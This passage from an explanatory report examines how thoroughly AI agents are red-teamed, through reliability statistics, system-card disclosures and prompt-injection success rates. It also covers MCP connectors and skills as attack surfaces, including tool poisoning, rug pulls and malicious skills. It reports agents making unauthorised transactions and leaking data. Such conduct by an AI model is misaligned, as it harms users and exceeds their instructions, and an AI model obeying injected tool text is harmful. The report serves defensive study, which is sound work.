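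A patch can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except a long run without failures afterwards. A red team that runs 150 clean episodes, patches the agent and then runs ten more can't simply count all 160 as tests of the patched agent.

These arguments are strongest for extreme reliability targets, and few people would expect a travel-booking agent to be as reliable as a flight-control system. A developer willing to accept one successful attack per 10,000 attacked tasks would need about 30,000 episodes with no successful attack, which would cost around \$112,500 with Astra under the earlier assumptions. A target of one in a million would cost about \$11 million. A developer can afford to test modest claims about average rates, provided that the attacks in the test resemble the ones the product will face. Littlewood and Strigini attach the same condition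 to their results, because a program that is reliable for one user may be much less reliable for another.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that no attack succeeded. Testers can also learn from the variety of what the agent did. An ecologist who catches 100 butterflies and finds many species represented by a single specimen should expect to have missed many more. The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number, called the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

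$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds enormous numbers of generated inputs to another program to find bugs. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a library that reads image files and treated each path through the library's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crashes, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. Böhme counted a crash as part of what defines a species, so the first crash would be a new species, and its probability could not exceed the probability of finding any new species.

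A red team could do the same with an agent by grouping its episodes by tool sequence and by whether the attack worked. Suppose 40 of the 160 clean episodes each followed a tool sequence that appeared only once. About 25% of further episodes (40/160) would then show a new combination of tool sequence and outcome.

The missing mass of 25% is a much weaker limit on successful attacks than the 1.9% from the rule of three. The fuzzing figure is weaker too, since the rule of three would give about 0.05 per million for a random sample of that size. The missing mass is more useful as a measure of coverage. A team can use it to learn that a quarter of the agent's behaviour is still unfamiliar, even when nobody can count the possible behaviours.

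Counting is harder when one test can reveal several new things. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which a program enters a rarely used region on its hundredth run. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of more than 10. Their correction counts the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. On eight real programs, the corrected estimator had about a fifth of the uncorrected one's error. The correction would also matter for agents, since one long episode can include dozens of actions that appear in no other episode.

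The estimate is also imprecise in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimator for a different purpose, cites a guarantee that the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\gamma$. At 95% confidence, this allows an error of 41 percentage points for 160 episodes and 3.6 points for 20,000. The invented team's 25% could therefore be anything from zero to 66%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical error may be much smaller.

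Even a huge sample leaves a wide margin of error for very rare events. With 63.6 million random inputs, the guarantee would allow an error of about 640 per million, some 90 times Böhme's estimate. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to the true value in every case. Good-Turing achieves this when there are many rare kinds whose frequencies fall off slowly, but a red team doesn't know in advance whether that is true of its agent.

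All of these formulas assume that testers keep sampling in the same way, but good testers build on whatever nearly worked. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) describe how the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, which they call adaptive bias. In Böhme's earlier experiment, for example, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes. His method forecast 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

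### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Even when every attack in a test fails, the attacks can also differ in how likely they were to succeed. One may have had no chance, while another would have worked once in a thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict model failures too rare for a small test to find.

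They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test.

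Suppose the best query in 100 works once in a million tries ($10^{-6}$), and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The formula predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase in queries, so the exponent shrinks to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 queries would therefore work about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the best of 1,000.

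Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ones, underestimated it in 72%.

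They also found that the total risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%.

Even with a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast can help a developer decide whether a rare failure is likely to appear after launch. In another experiment, the forecasts helped choose between two models for writing attacks within a fixed computing budget, one of which needed more computing than the other. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference. Always choosing the model that was more often the better option would have been right 54% of the time.

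Applying the method to agents would be expensive. For most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular reply directly from the model, without generating many replies. An agent's success depends on a chain of actions, so testers would have to estimate its probability by repeating the episode. Running 1,000 configurations 100 times each would take 100,000 episodes, which would cost \$375,000 with Astra at 15 minutes an episode. Even then, testers almost certainly couldn't tell an attack that works once in a million tries from one that never works.

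The published forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the models were from 2024. More importantly, Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model.

### When the attacker picks the configuration

A random test estimates an average. If $q_c$ is the share of episodes in configuration $c$ and $p_c$ is the chance that an attack succeeds there, the test estimates

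$$\bar p=\sum_c q_c\,p_c.$$

An attacker who can choose the configuration, by contrast, cares about the largest $p_c$. In the invented agent, suppose that every attack succeeds on 100 of the 270,000 configurations and fails on the rest. An attacker who knows one of those 100 will succeed on the first try, but the average success rate is 0.04%, and a random sample of 160 episodes has about a 6% chance of including any of them.

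A team can learn almost nothing about a single configuration from a limit on the average failure rate. The average could be 1.9% even if about 5,000 of the 270,000 configurations failed every time. A team sampling at random would need about 810,000 clean episodes to rule out, with 95% confidence, that one particular configuration always fails. Trying each configuration once would rule this out with 270,000 episodes. But if attacks on the weak configuration succeed only 10% of the time, one try each is not enough, and random sampling would require about 8.1 million clean episodes.

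Sampling real customers' episodes can still miss a vulnerable configuration. If the configuration occurs in one episode in ten million, developers could watch a million episodes without seeing it. But an attacker can sometimes create it on purpose, for example by sending an invoice that makes the agent open a particular connector.

An attacker can also choose an attack that was never in the sample. Repeating the old injections against CAISI's Claude agent a million times would have measured their 11% success rate very precisely, but it would not have shown how often new injections could succeed. The new ones reached 81%.

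## What developers disclose about their red teaming

The calculations in the last section used an invented agent with assumed configurations and episode lengths. For real products, most of the public evidence is in system cards, which developers publish at release to describe a product's tests and safeguards.

Three OpenAI system cards show how much a developer may disclose about its red teaming. The ChatGPT agent card came out in July 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed three weeks later and covers a model that could browse the web and use connectors inside ChatGPT. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model OpenAI has released widely. In this table, "not stated" means that OpenAI's account of its red teaming does not include the information.

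| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 16 biology specialists, FAR.AI, UK AISI, CAISI, several cybersecurity organisations, novices | Over 400 external testers | Four private firms, SecureBio, Gray Swan, internal staff |
| Hours | 40 by FAR.AI; 31 to 45 by biology experts testing capability; otherwise not stated | Over 5,000 in total, of which 460 are itemised | Not stated |
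| Attempts | Not stated (179 submissions) | 28,367 in one campaign, almost a million conversations in another; otherwise not stated | 1,810 selected injection attacks; otherwise not stated |
| Risk areas | Biology, prompt injection | Violent attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection, bioweapons | Biological and cyber jailbreaks, prompt injection |
| Tools active | Browsing and other tools in the specialists' tests | Browsing and code in biology tests, connectors in injection tests | Coding, tool use and computer use in injection tests; otherwise not stated |
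| Environments | Pre-release web interface | Internal platform, programming interface, ChatGPT | Testing interface for outside firms |
| Episode length | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Early versions on for the specialists | Prototype monitors on in biology tests | On for the outside firms, off in some internal tests |
| Computing | Not stated | Not stated | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part |

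Without the episode lengths, nobody outside can convert the hours into a number of episodes.

The safeguards can also differ between versions of one product. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions outside the user's instructions and can pause the agent when it detects a serious problem. The monitor runs in ChatGPT, in the coding agent Codex and on one of the two APIs that OpenAI discusses. Some requests on that API include nothing to link them into a single episode, and for those the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the agent. Testers who try Astra in ChatGPT with the monitor on would therefore learn little about an agent that a customer builds on those requests.

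### How OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent

Nearly all the figures that OpenAI published about its human red teaming of ChatGPT agent concern biological risk rather than prompt injection.

The 16 biology specialists all had relevant doctorates and had red-teamed OpenAI's models before. They made 179 submissions and believed the agent had behaved unsafely in 110 of them. They considered the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each, OpenAI either patched the product or decided that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many submissions led to patches.

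The specialists submitted conversations when they thought they had found something, so the total of 179 leaves out failed attacks that nobody submitted. This means that 16 out of 179, or 9%, isn't an attack success rate. The success rate would be 3.2% if they made 500 attempts and 0.8% if they made 2,000.

FAR.AI tested the agent separately for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of defence but not all, and concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI's account also includes a warning that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat much of the system.

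The day after launch, the technology news site VentureBeat combined these two campaigns, reporting that 16 "PhD security researchers" were given 40 hours to test the product. The 16 were specialists with doctorates in fields relevant to biosafety, and the 40 hours were FAR.AI's. OpenAI did not state how long the specialists worked, so multiplying 16 by 40 would give 640 hours of testing that nobody had reported. VentureBeat also counted only the 110 submissions marked unsafe and said they included prompt injections, although the specialists' campaign was about biology.

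UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. The early testing used OpenAI's o3, an older model, with an earlier set of safeguards. All seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them. This is evidence that a team can find some of a product's weaknesses before the product exists. UK AISI got better results than FAR.AI, perhaps because it had access to the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, or perhaps because it spent more time. OpenAI did not disclose how many hours UK AISI spent, so outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

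Some of the security testing of ChatGPT agent came too late to affect its launch. According to OpenAI, CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later red-teamed the released version.

Other biology tests measured what the agent could do for an attacker. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours with a version that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing, and seven other experts spent three to five hours each. The seven experts found the agent weaker at tasks that required it to act than at knowledge questions. OpenAI thought incomplete responses and technical glitches might explain this. If so, a more reliable release could be more capable than the tested version.

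OpenAI also gave novices two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. Each group had 33 to 48 people. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but a study of this size could easily miss a smaller one.

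OpenAI tested account bans by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process flagged every tester who was active in those two days, and staff banned all of their accounts. This is good evidence that the process catches people who attack the product all day, but weaker evidence that it would catch someone who makes a few malicious requests a week and otherwise uses the agent normally.

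### Missing figures on prompt injection

OpenAI had cybersecurity organisations and internal staff look for prompt injections in ChatGPT agent, but it didn't disclose how many testers took part, how many hours they spent, how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much effort went into testing for prompt injection, the risk that depends most on the product being an agent.

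OpenAI did publish scores for the model's resistance to injections without the surrounding safeguards. In two tests, attackers tried to make the agent send data to them:

| Data the attacker wanted | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 | Operator with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Had to be fetched by the agent | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The new product resisted a smaller share of attacks in both tests than the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. VentureBeat listed the same scores as "security improvements after red team discoveries" because it compared them only with the GPT-4o version of Operator. Both comparisons are between different products, so neither can isolate the effect of red teaming.

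OpenAI did not say how many cases the tests contained. With 100 cases per product, even the gap between 67% and 75% could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 randomly chosen cases it would almost certainly be real.

OpenAI does report the number of cases for two other results, but both numbers are very small. It manually tried eight tasks in which the agent might share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. The agent also passed all ten manual tests of whether it would refuse to use highly sensitive personal data to make high-stakes decisions about people, such as those on housing or credit.

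The formula that gave an upper limit of 1.9% for 160 clean episodes gives 31% for eight and 26% for ten. An agent that failed 30% of the time on tasks like those in the set of eight would still have more than a 5% chance of passing them all. The formula assumes a random sample, but OpenAI chose the eight tasks because it considered them risky. That makes the clean result somewhat more reassuring, although the tasks cover only the mistakes its staff thought of.

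### How much of GPT-5's testing concerned agents

OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that over 400 external testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours red teaming the model. Around the time of release, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the same sentence with the figure "more than 9,000 hours". OpenAI seems to have revised the number later, and it doesn't explain the change alongside the current figure.

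The average is about 12 hours per tester, but the work was divided unevenly between campaigns:

| Campaign | Testers | Hours | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological jailbreaks through the programming interface | 19 | About 380 over ten days | 46 potential jailbreaks |
| FAR.AI | Not stated | 80 over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities |
| Violent attack planning | 25 | Not stated | GPT-5 judged safer than o3 in 65% of comparisons |
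| Injections through connectors | Two groups | Not stated; two weeks | 47 findings, ten of them notable |
| Gray Swan | Not stated | Not stated | 277 jailbreak reports |
| Microsoft | Over 70 | Not stated; several weeks | Judged one of OpenAI's safest models |

OpenAI reports hours for only the first two campaigns, both of which tested safeguards against biological misuse. Together they took 460 hours, at most 9% of the total, and OpenAI doesn't assign the remaining 4,540 or more to any campaign. It is also unclear whether the 400 include the testers from Microsoft, which is closely tied to OpenAI.

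The connector campaign tested an agent product because it covered ChatGPT's connectors and the safeguards around them, whereas separate automated tests covered only the model. OpenAI changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before release but left some of the identified risks for later work.

The size of the two groups in that campaign is a guess, but if each had five people working full time, they would have worked 800 hours in two weeks, or 16% of the 5,000 hours. At 15 minutes an episode, they could have run 3,200 episodes, enough to try 1.2% of the invented agent's 270,000 configurations once. With two people in each group, the hours, episodes and percentages would all be 60% lower.

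The biology campaigns may also count as agent red teaming, depending on how "agent" is defined. GPT-5 could browse the web and run code during them, so it was technically working as an agent. But the testers were trying to extract dangerous information, which does little to test whether the model would send a user's files to a stranger. In the violent attack campaign, testers compared written replies from two models side by side, which is mainly a test of a chatbot.

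Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs contests to attack them, provided the clearest count of attempts. Its participants made 28,367 attempts on ten biological goals and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98% per attempt. OpenAI grouped the reports into six distinct jailbreaks and examined ten examples of each. It found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two weren't real violations.

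Microsoft's campaign was larger. Its red team used automated tools to run almost a million adversarial conversations across 18 areas of harm, from malware to emotional dependency, or roughly 55,000 per area on average. That is a lot of testing for a chatbot, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the model could use tools in those conversations. If it couldn't, the conversations would add nothing to the coverage of connectors.

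OpenAI also reused earlier results. GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI reprinted the old figures instead of testing the monitors in isolation again. The first monitor, which detects any biological content, had caught 96% of it. The second, which classifies whether that content is dangerous, had caught 84% of a deliberately difficult set. Reusing these figures is sensible as long as the monitors process similar conversations in both products. That was less certain for GPT-5 because OpenAI also offered it through its API, which customers can use to build their own products. The 19 biology testers did attack the model through the API, and OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked the three reports that contained practically useful information.

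### Computing time instead of hours

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting some of its red-teaming effort in computing time. One part of the automated red teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or almost 23 years of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The estimate covers only the computing used by Astra itself, not by the models that attacked it.

This is a much larger effort than any the earlier cards describe, but its coverage can't be calculated without knowing how many GPU-hours each attempt used. If each attempt used a tenth of a GPU-hour, OpenAI made two million, or about seven for every configuration of the invented agent. If each used ten GPU-hours, it made 20,000, enough to try only 7% of the configurations once. But OpenAI was using the automated search to look for jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, and probably didn't spread the attempts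 evenly over configurations.

GPU-hours from different years are also hard to compare. OpenAI says newer attackers, such as its automated red-teaming model GPT-Red, make testing more effective for the same amount of computing. OpenAI's internal attackers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, which real attackers can't see.

The automated searches found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop cyberattacks. OpenAI added safeguards against them but did not say how many jailbreaks the searches found.

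Four private firms also attacked Astra, using a testing interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required getting help that the policies prohibit while leaving the model able to do the work well. A jailbreak that worked only once or made the model much less competent might not have counted.

OpenAI gave no hours or attempts for the four firms, so their clean result can't be turned into a limit on the success rate.

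The card contains more detail about a different kind of test, in which nobody attacked the agent but the tasks invited mistakes. OpenAI placed Astra in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It then reported how often things went wrong, with and without a policy telling the agent when to ask the user for confirmation:

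| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |

This breakdown is helpful because it reports each harmful outcome separately, with and without one safeguard. The policy seems to have prevented some bad purchases but no data leaks, a difference that a single overall rate would have hidden. However, OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't tell whether 0.0% means no failures in 50 tasks or in 5,000.

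OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, which comes close to measuring coverage by real usage. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that internal use differs from customers' use. The tasks were also ordinary work, with no attacker trying to interfere.

### Results by surface and number of attempts

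Anthropic reported the injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that it has since replaced, in a more informative way. VentureBeat describes a 212-page system card that separates the results by surface, meaning the kind of environment in which the agent works, as well as by number of attempts and by whether extra safeguards were on. The card covers four surfaces. VentureBeat gives figures for the strongest and the weakest:

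| Surface | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not reported by VentureBeat |
| Computer controlled through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | Not reported by VentureBeat |
| Computer controlled through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model could look almost invulnerable or very weak depending on the setting in which it was attacked. Someone who saw only the coding result might reasonably give the agent control of a whole desktop, where a persistent attacker succeeded more than half the time even with the safeguards on.

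The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate after 200 attempts would have been far higher than it was, so the scenarios probably varied widely in difficulty, as they did in CAISI's hijacking tests. Against a persistent attacker, the safeguards lowered the rate by about a quarter.

VentureBeat compared this card with two from competitors. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks but didn't break down attack success rates by surface or number of attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. Promptfoo, an outside firm, tested GPT-5.2 and found that the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns. The missing figures could therefore have changed a customer's opinion of the product.

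VentureBeat's comparison table also lists "400+ external testers" for GPT-5.2, but the article says elsewhere that those testers worked on the original GPT-5. A customer who relied on the table would wrongly think that the testers had worked on GPT-5.2.

OpenAI has since begun to publish results for repeated attempts. It tested 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's injection contests, which covered coding, computer use and the use of other tools. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

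OpenAI's internal tests gave much lower rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, and direct attacks in chat about 0.05% of the time. For Astra, the indirect rate fell to 0.21%. Part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from the number of tries, because 15 independent attempts at 0.21% would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success. The attacks also differed. GPT-Red generated the ones in OpenAI's internal test, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra to resist injections. A model may resist the kind of attack it was trained on better than an unfamiliar kind.

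These tests also change from one release to the next. Anthropic dropped its measure of direct injections for Opus 4.6, on the grounds that indirect ones matter more to businesses. OpenAI retired two older injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. Both decisions make sense, but they prevent anyone from tracking a single measure over several years.

### Why developers withhold detail

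OpenAI left the injection attacks out of ChatGPT agent's card "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". It gave a similar reason for describing only some of GPT-5's defences. The biological sections of its cards are public summaries of longer internal reports, which contain information that could help an attacker. For Astra, OpenAI withheld the scenarios it uses to study biological attacks, but showed them to selected outside experts.

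Developers have good reasons to keep a working attack secret, especially before a patch exists. A successful injection is often just text, and anyone who reads it can copy it.

These reasons are weaker grounds for withholding totals. An attacker gains little from learning that a team spent 300 hours on prompt injection, or made 10,000 attempts with an average of three connectors active. OpenAI has published the number of hours spent on one biological red-teaming campaign and the number of attempts made in another, even though it worries about severe harm in that area. It could presumably do the same for prompt injection.

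Publishing a full list of tested configurations is harder to justify, because anyone could use it to find the connectors nobody had red-teamed and attack those first. A developer could avoid this by publishing only the share of configurations it tested and giving the list to an institute such as UK AISI, which already sees OpenAI's internal policies.

Developers may also withhold results for commercial reasons. A developer that reports a 57% success rate can look worse than one that reports nothing, even if the other developer's product is worse. The public cards don't show how much this affects what developers publish.

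### Which coverage figures outsiders can calculate

An outsider can calculate how quickly some testers found problems. The 19 biology testers of GPT-5 took about eight hours to find each potential jailbreak, but only three of their 46 reports, or one per 127 hours, contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon. FAR.AI took about 13 hours to find each partial vulnerability in ChatGPT agent. These rates help estimate how much effort an attack takes, but they depend on the testers' skill and access and don't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

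Success rates per attempt are available for a few campaigns, such as Gray Swan's biological one. When a developer gives the number of clean tests, as OpenAI did for the sets of eight and ten, readers can also work out an upper limit on the failure rate for similar tasks.

Configuration coverage can't be calculated for any of the three OpenAI products. It is the number of combinations of tools, permissions and safeguards that testers attacked, divided by the number that customers could create. A reader could estimate the second number from a product's list of connectors, but the cards mention the combinations testers attacked only in general terms.

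Measuring coverage by usage requires knowing both the mix of tasks in the red team's tests and the mix that customers run. The simulated Codex tasks provide one of these mixes for OpenAI's own staff. Measuring coverage by expected harm would also require the developer's estimates of losses, which none of the three cards contains.

Technique coverage is only slightly easier to assess. OpenAI published six groups of biological jailbreaks that worked in one campaign, but not the kinds that testers tried without success. For prompt injections it published neither list, so readers can't tell whether the testers of ChatGPT agent tried all six classes in the PIAtlas taxonomy or only two.

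The cards show roughly which harmful outcomes were tested. Testers of ChatGPT agent looked mainly for prompt injections that would steal data, and the published injection scores cover stolen data and irrelevant instructions. OpenAI says the risk also includes actions the user never intended, such as an unwanted purchase. It reports that the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in one test, but that test covered the agent's own mistakes. The card gives no separate result for attacks that try to make the agent spend the user's money.

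## Third-party connectors and tools as a surface without a fixed size

If an agent product accepts third-party tools, its developer can't know before launch how many configurations customers could create, because people keep writing new tools.

### How an agent gains outside tools

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) divides an MCP connection into three parts. The host is the application the user talks to, such as a chat assistant. The server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a calendar or creating an invoice. A client inside the host maintains the connection to the server.

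When a session begins, the host asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and writes the inputs. The server then runs the tool and returns a result, which the model also reads. Whoever controls the server writes the descriptions and can alter the results, so either can carry a prompt injection. Researchers call an injection in a description "tool poisoning."

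Some servers run on the user's own computer, with the user's access to its files. Others run on someone else's machine and communicate over the internet. Users can find servers in a directory, such as the one Anthropic maintains for its assistant Claude, or in the official MCP registry, where anyone can publish. They can also paste in a server's address directly.

Agents also gain abilities from skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. *SkillProbe* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, describes ClawHub as the main open registry for Anthropic's skill format. A skill can be dangerous without adding any tools, because its instructions can direct the agent to misuse the ones it already has. Plug-ins are packages that can combine skills, connectors and other add-ons.

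### A count that changes every day

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, when the registry was 11 months old. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days from the end of April, during which it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966, an average of about 174 a day.

The hypothetical agent with 20 connectors had 1,350 possible sets of up to three, but a user who can pick any three servers from the registry has about 1.7 trillion possible sets. Testing each server just once, with three servers per 15-minute episode, would take about 1,800 hours. New servers in the registry would add more than 14 hours of testing every day.

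Most of these servers probably have very few users, since the median server has a single star on GitHub. A developer who measures coverage by usage could reasonably skip thousands of them, but an attacker can still publish an obscure server and persuade one valuable target to install it.

Servers also change after people install them. Kraishan compared successive published versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. About 51% had changed their description, packages or network address. About 41% had changed their description or destination at least once while every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but a client can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

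Bharti reports less change, with about 75% of servers never changing during the 89 days and 11.9% changing within 30 days. The two studies roughly agree when they use the same denominator, because the 4,547 servers that changed in Kraishan's census make up 21% of the whole registry.

Bharti tested whether developers could recheck only the servers that change most often. The busiest 5% of servers made 61% of the recorded changes, but rechecking the 5% with the most past changes caught only 13% to 17% of the servers that changed next, because about half of those were new and had no history to rank.

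Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and scanning the whole registry at regular intervals. A weekly scan would require about 2,700 checks a day. A program can do that many if each check only involves reading one short description, but 2,700 agent episodes of 15 minutes each would take 675 hours.

Both studies probably miss many changes, because the registry doesn't record the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools in 9,273 versions of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The study then used a language model to make realistic changes to a set of working servers, and GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7%. A change in tools can therefore alter an agent's behaviour even without an attack.

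Many servers also stop working. In a sample that Liu and colleagues checked weekly, the share of remote servers that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. Padilla found that 41.6% of 464 live servers were gone three days later, perhaps because many servers found by searching the open internet are short-lived experiments. Some of the tools a red team tests may no longer exist when the product launches.

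### How many have security faults

Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness and found at least one apparent high-severity fault in 11.1% of them. When Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 7.6% of servers. Most of the remaining faults involved servers open to the network without proper authentication. The scanner found no tool poisoning, but it could recognise only fairly obvious wording.

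Padilla tested 414 live servers instead of reading their code. Of these, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access, and the tests uncovered 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the servers' developers. A server without OAuth is not necessarily dangerous, since one that only reports the weather may not need a login.

Researchers have scanned skills as well as servers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found high-severity faults in 5.2%. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that 26.1% of those skills had at least one vulnerability. The sample excluded skills whose source had disappeared, and marketplaces may have removed some of those because they were malicious.

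*Context Matters* also compares the share of their own skills that marketplaces report as suspicious: 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences this large may come from the scanners as much as from the skills, so a low percentage is weak evidence that a marketplace is safe.

Some skills are deliberate attacks. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco noted in March that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from skills, confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand, but its researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged. In the dataset behind *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a single actor using templates produced 54.1% of the malicious skills. A test set drawn from that dataset could therefore contain many examples but few kinds of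 attack.

### What a list made before launch leaves out

The official registry's earliest record dates from September 2025, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, so those who tested the product before launch could not have used the registry's list to choose connectors.

A tool can also become harmful after a developer has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull". An attacker submits a server with harmless descriptions, waits for it to pass review and then replaces the descriptions with poisoned ones. *MCP-38* warns that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

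Anthropic's directory deals with part of this problem. When a listed connector moves to a new address, Anthropic keeps the user's existing connection on the old one until the user removes it and connects again. But the owner can change what the connector does without changing its address. Anthropic's *Connector verification* warns users that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time.

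Harm can also arise when every connector works as intended. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent gathers the customer's address, purchases and refunds from several services, then posts them to a Slack channel that the company shares with an outside collections firm. Testing each service separately would not have revealed the leak.

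Companies also connect agents to private tools, such as an internal payroll system. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of how developers describe MCP tools, acknowledges that public samples may miss the servers that provide these private tools. An AI developer's red team can build an imitation payroll system, but must guess which tools the real one offers and who has access to them.

### Searching for harmful combinations

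Jung and colleagues at Meta designed X-AgentRed to find harmful combinations such as the billing leak. They simulated 30 services with a total of 914 tools. These tools allow more than 600 trillion sequences of five calls, so the system needs a way to choose promising ones.

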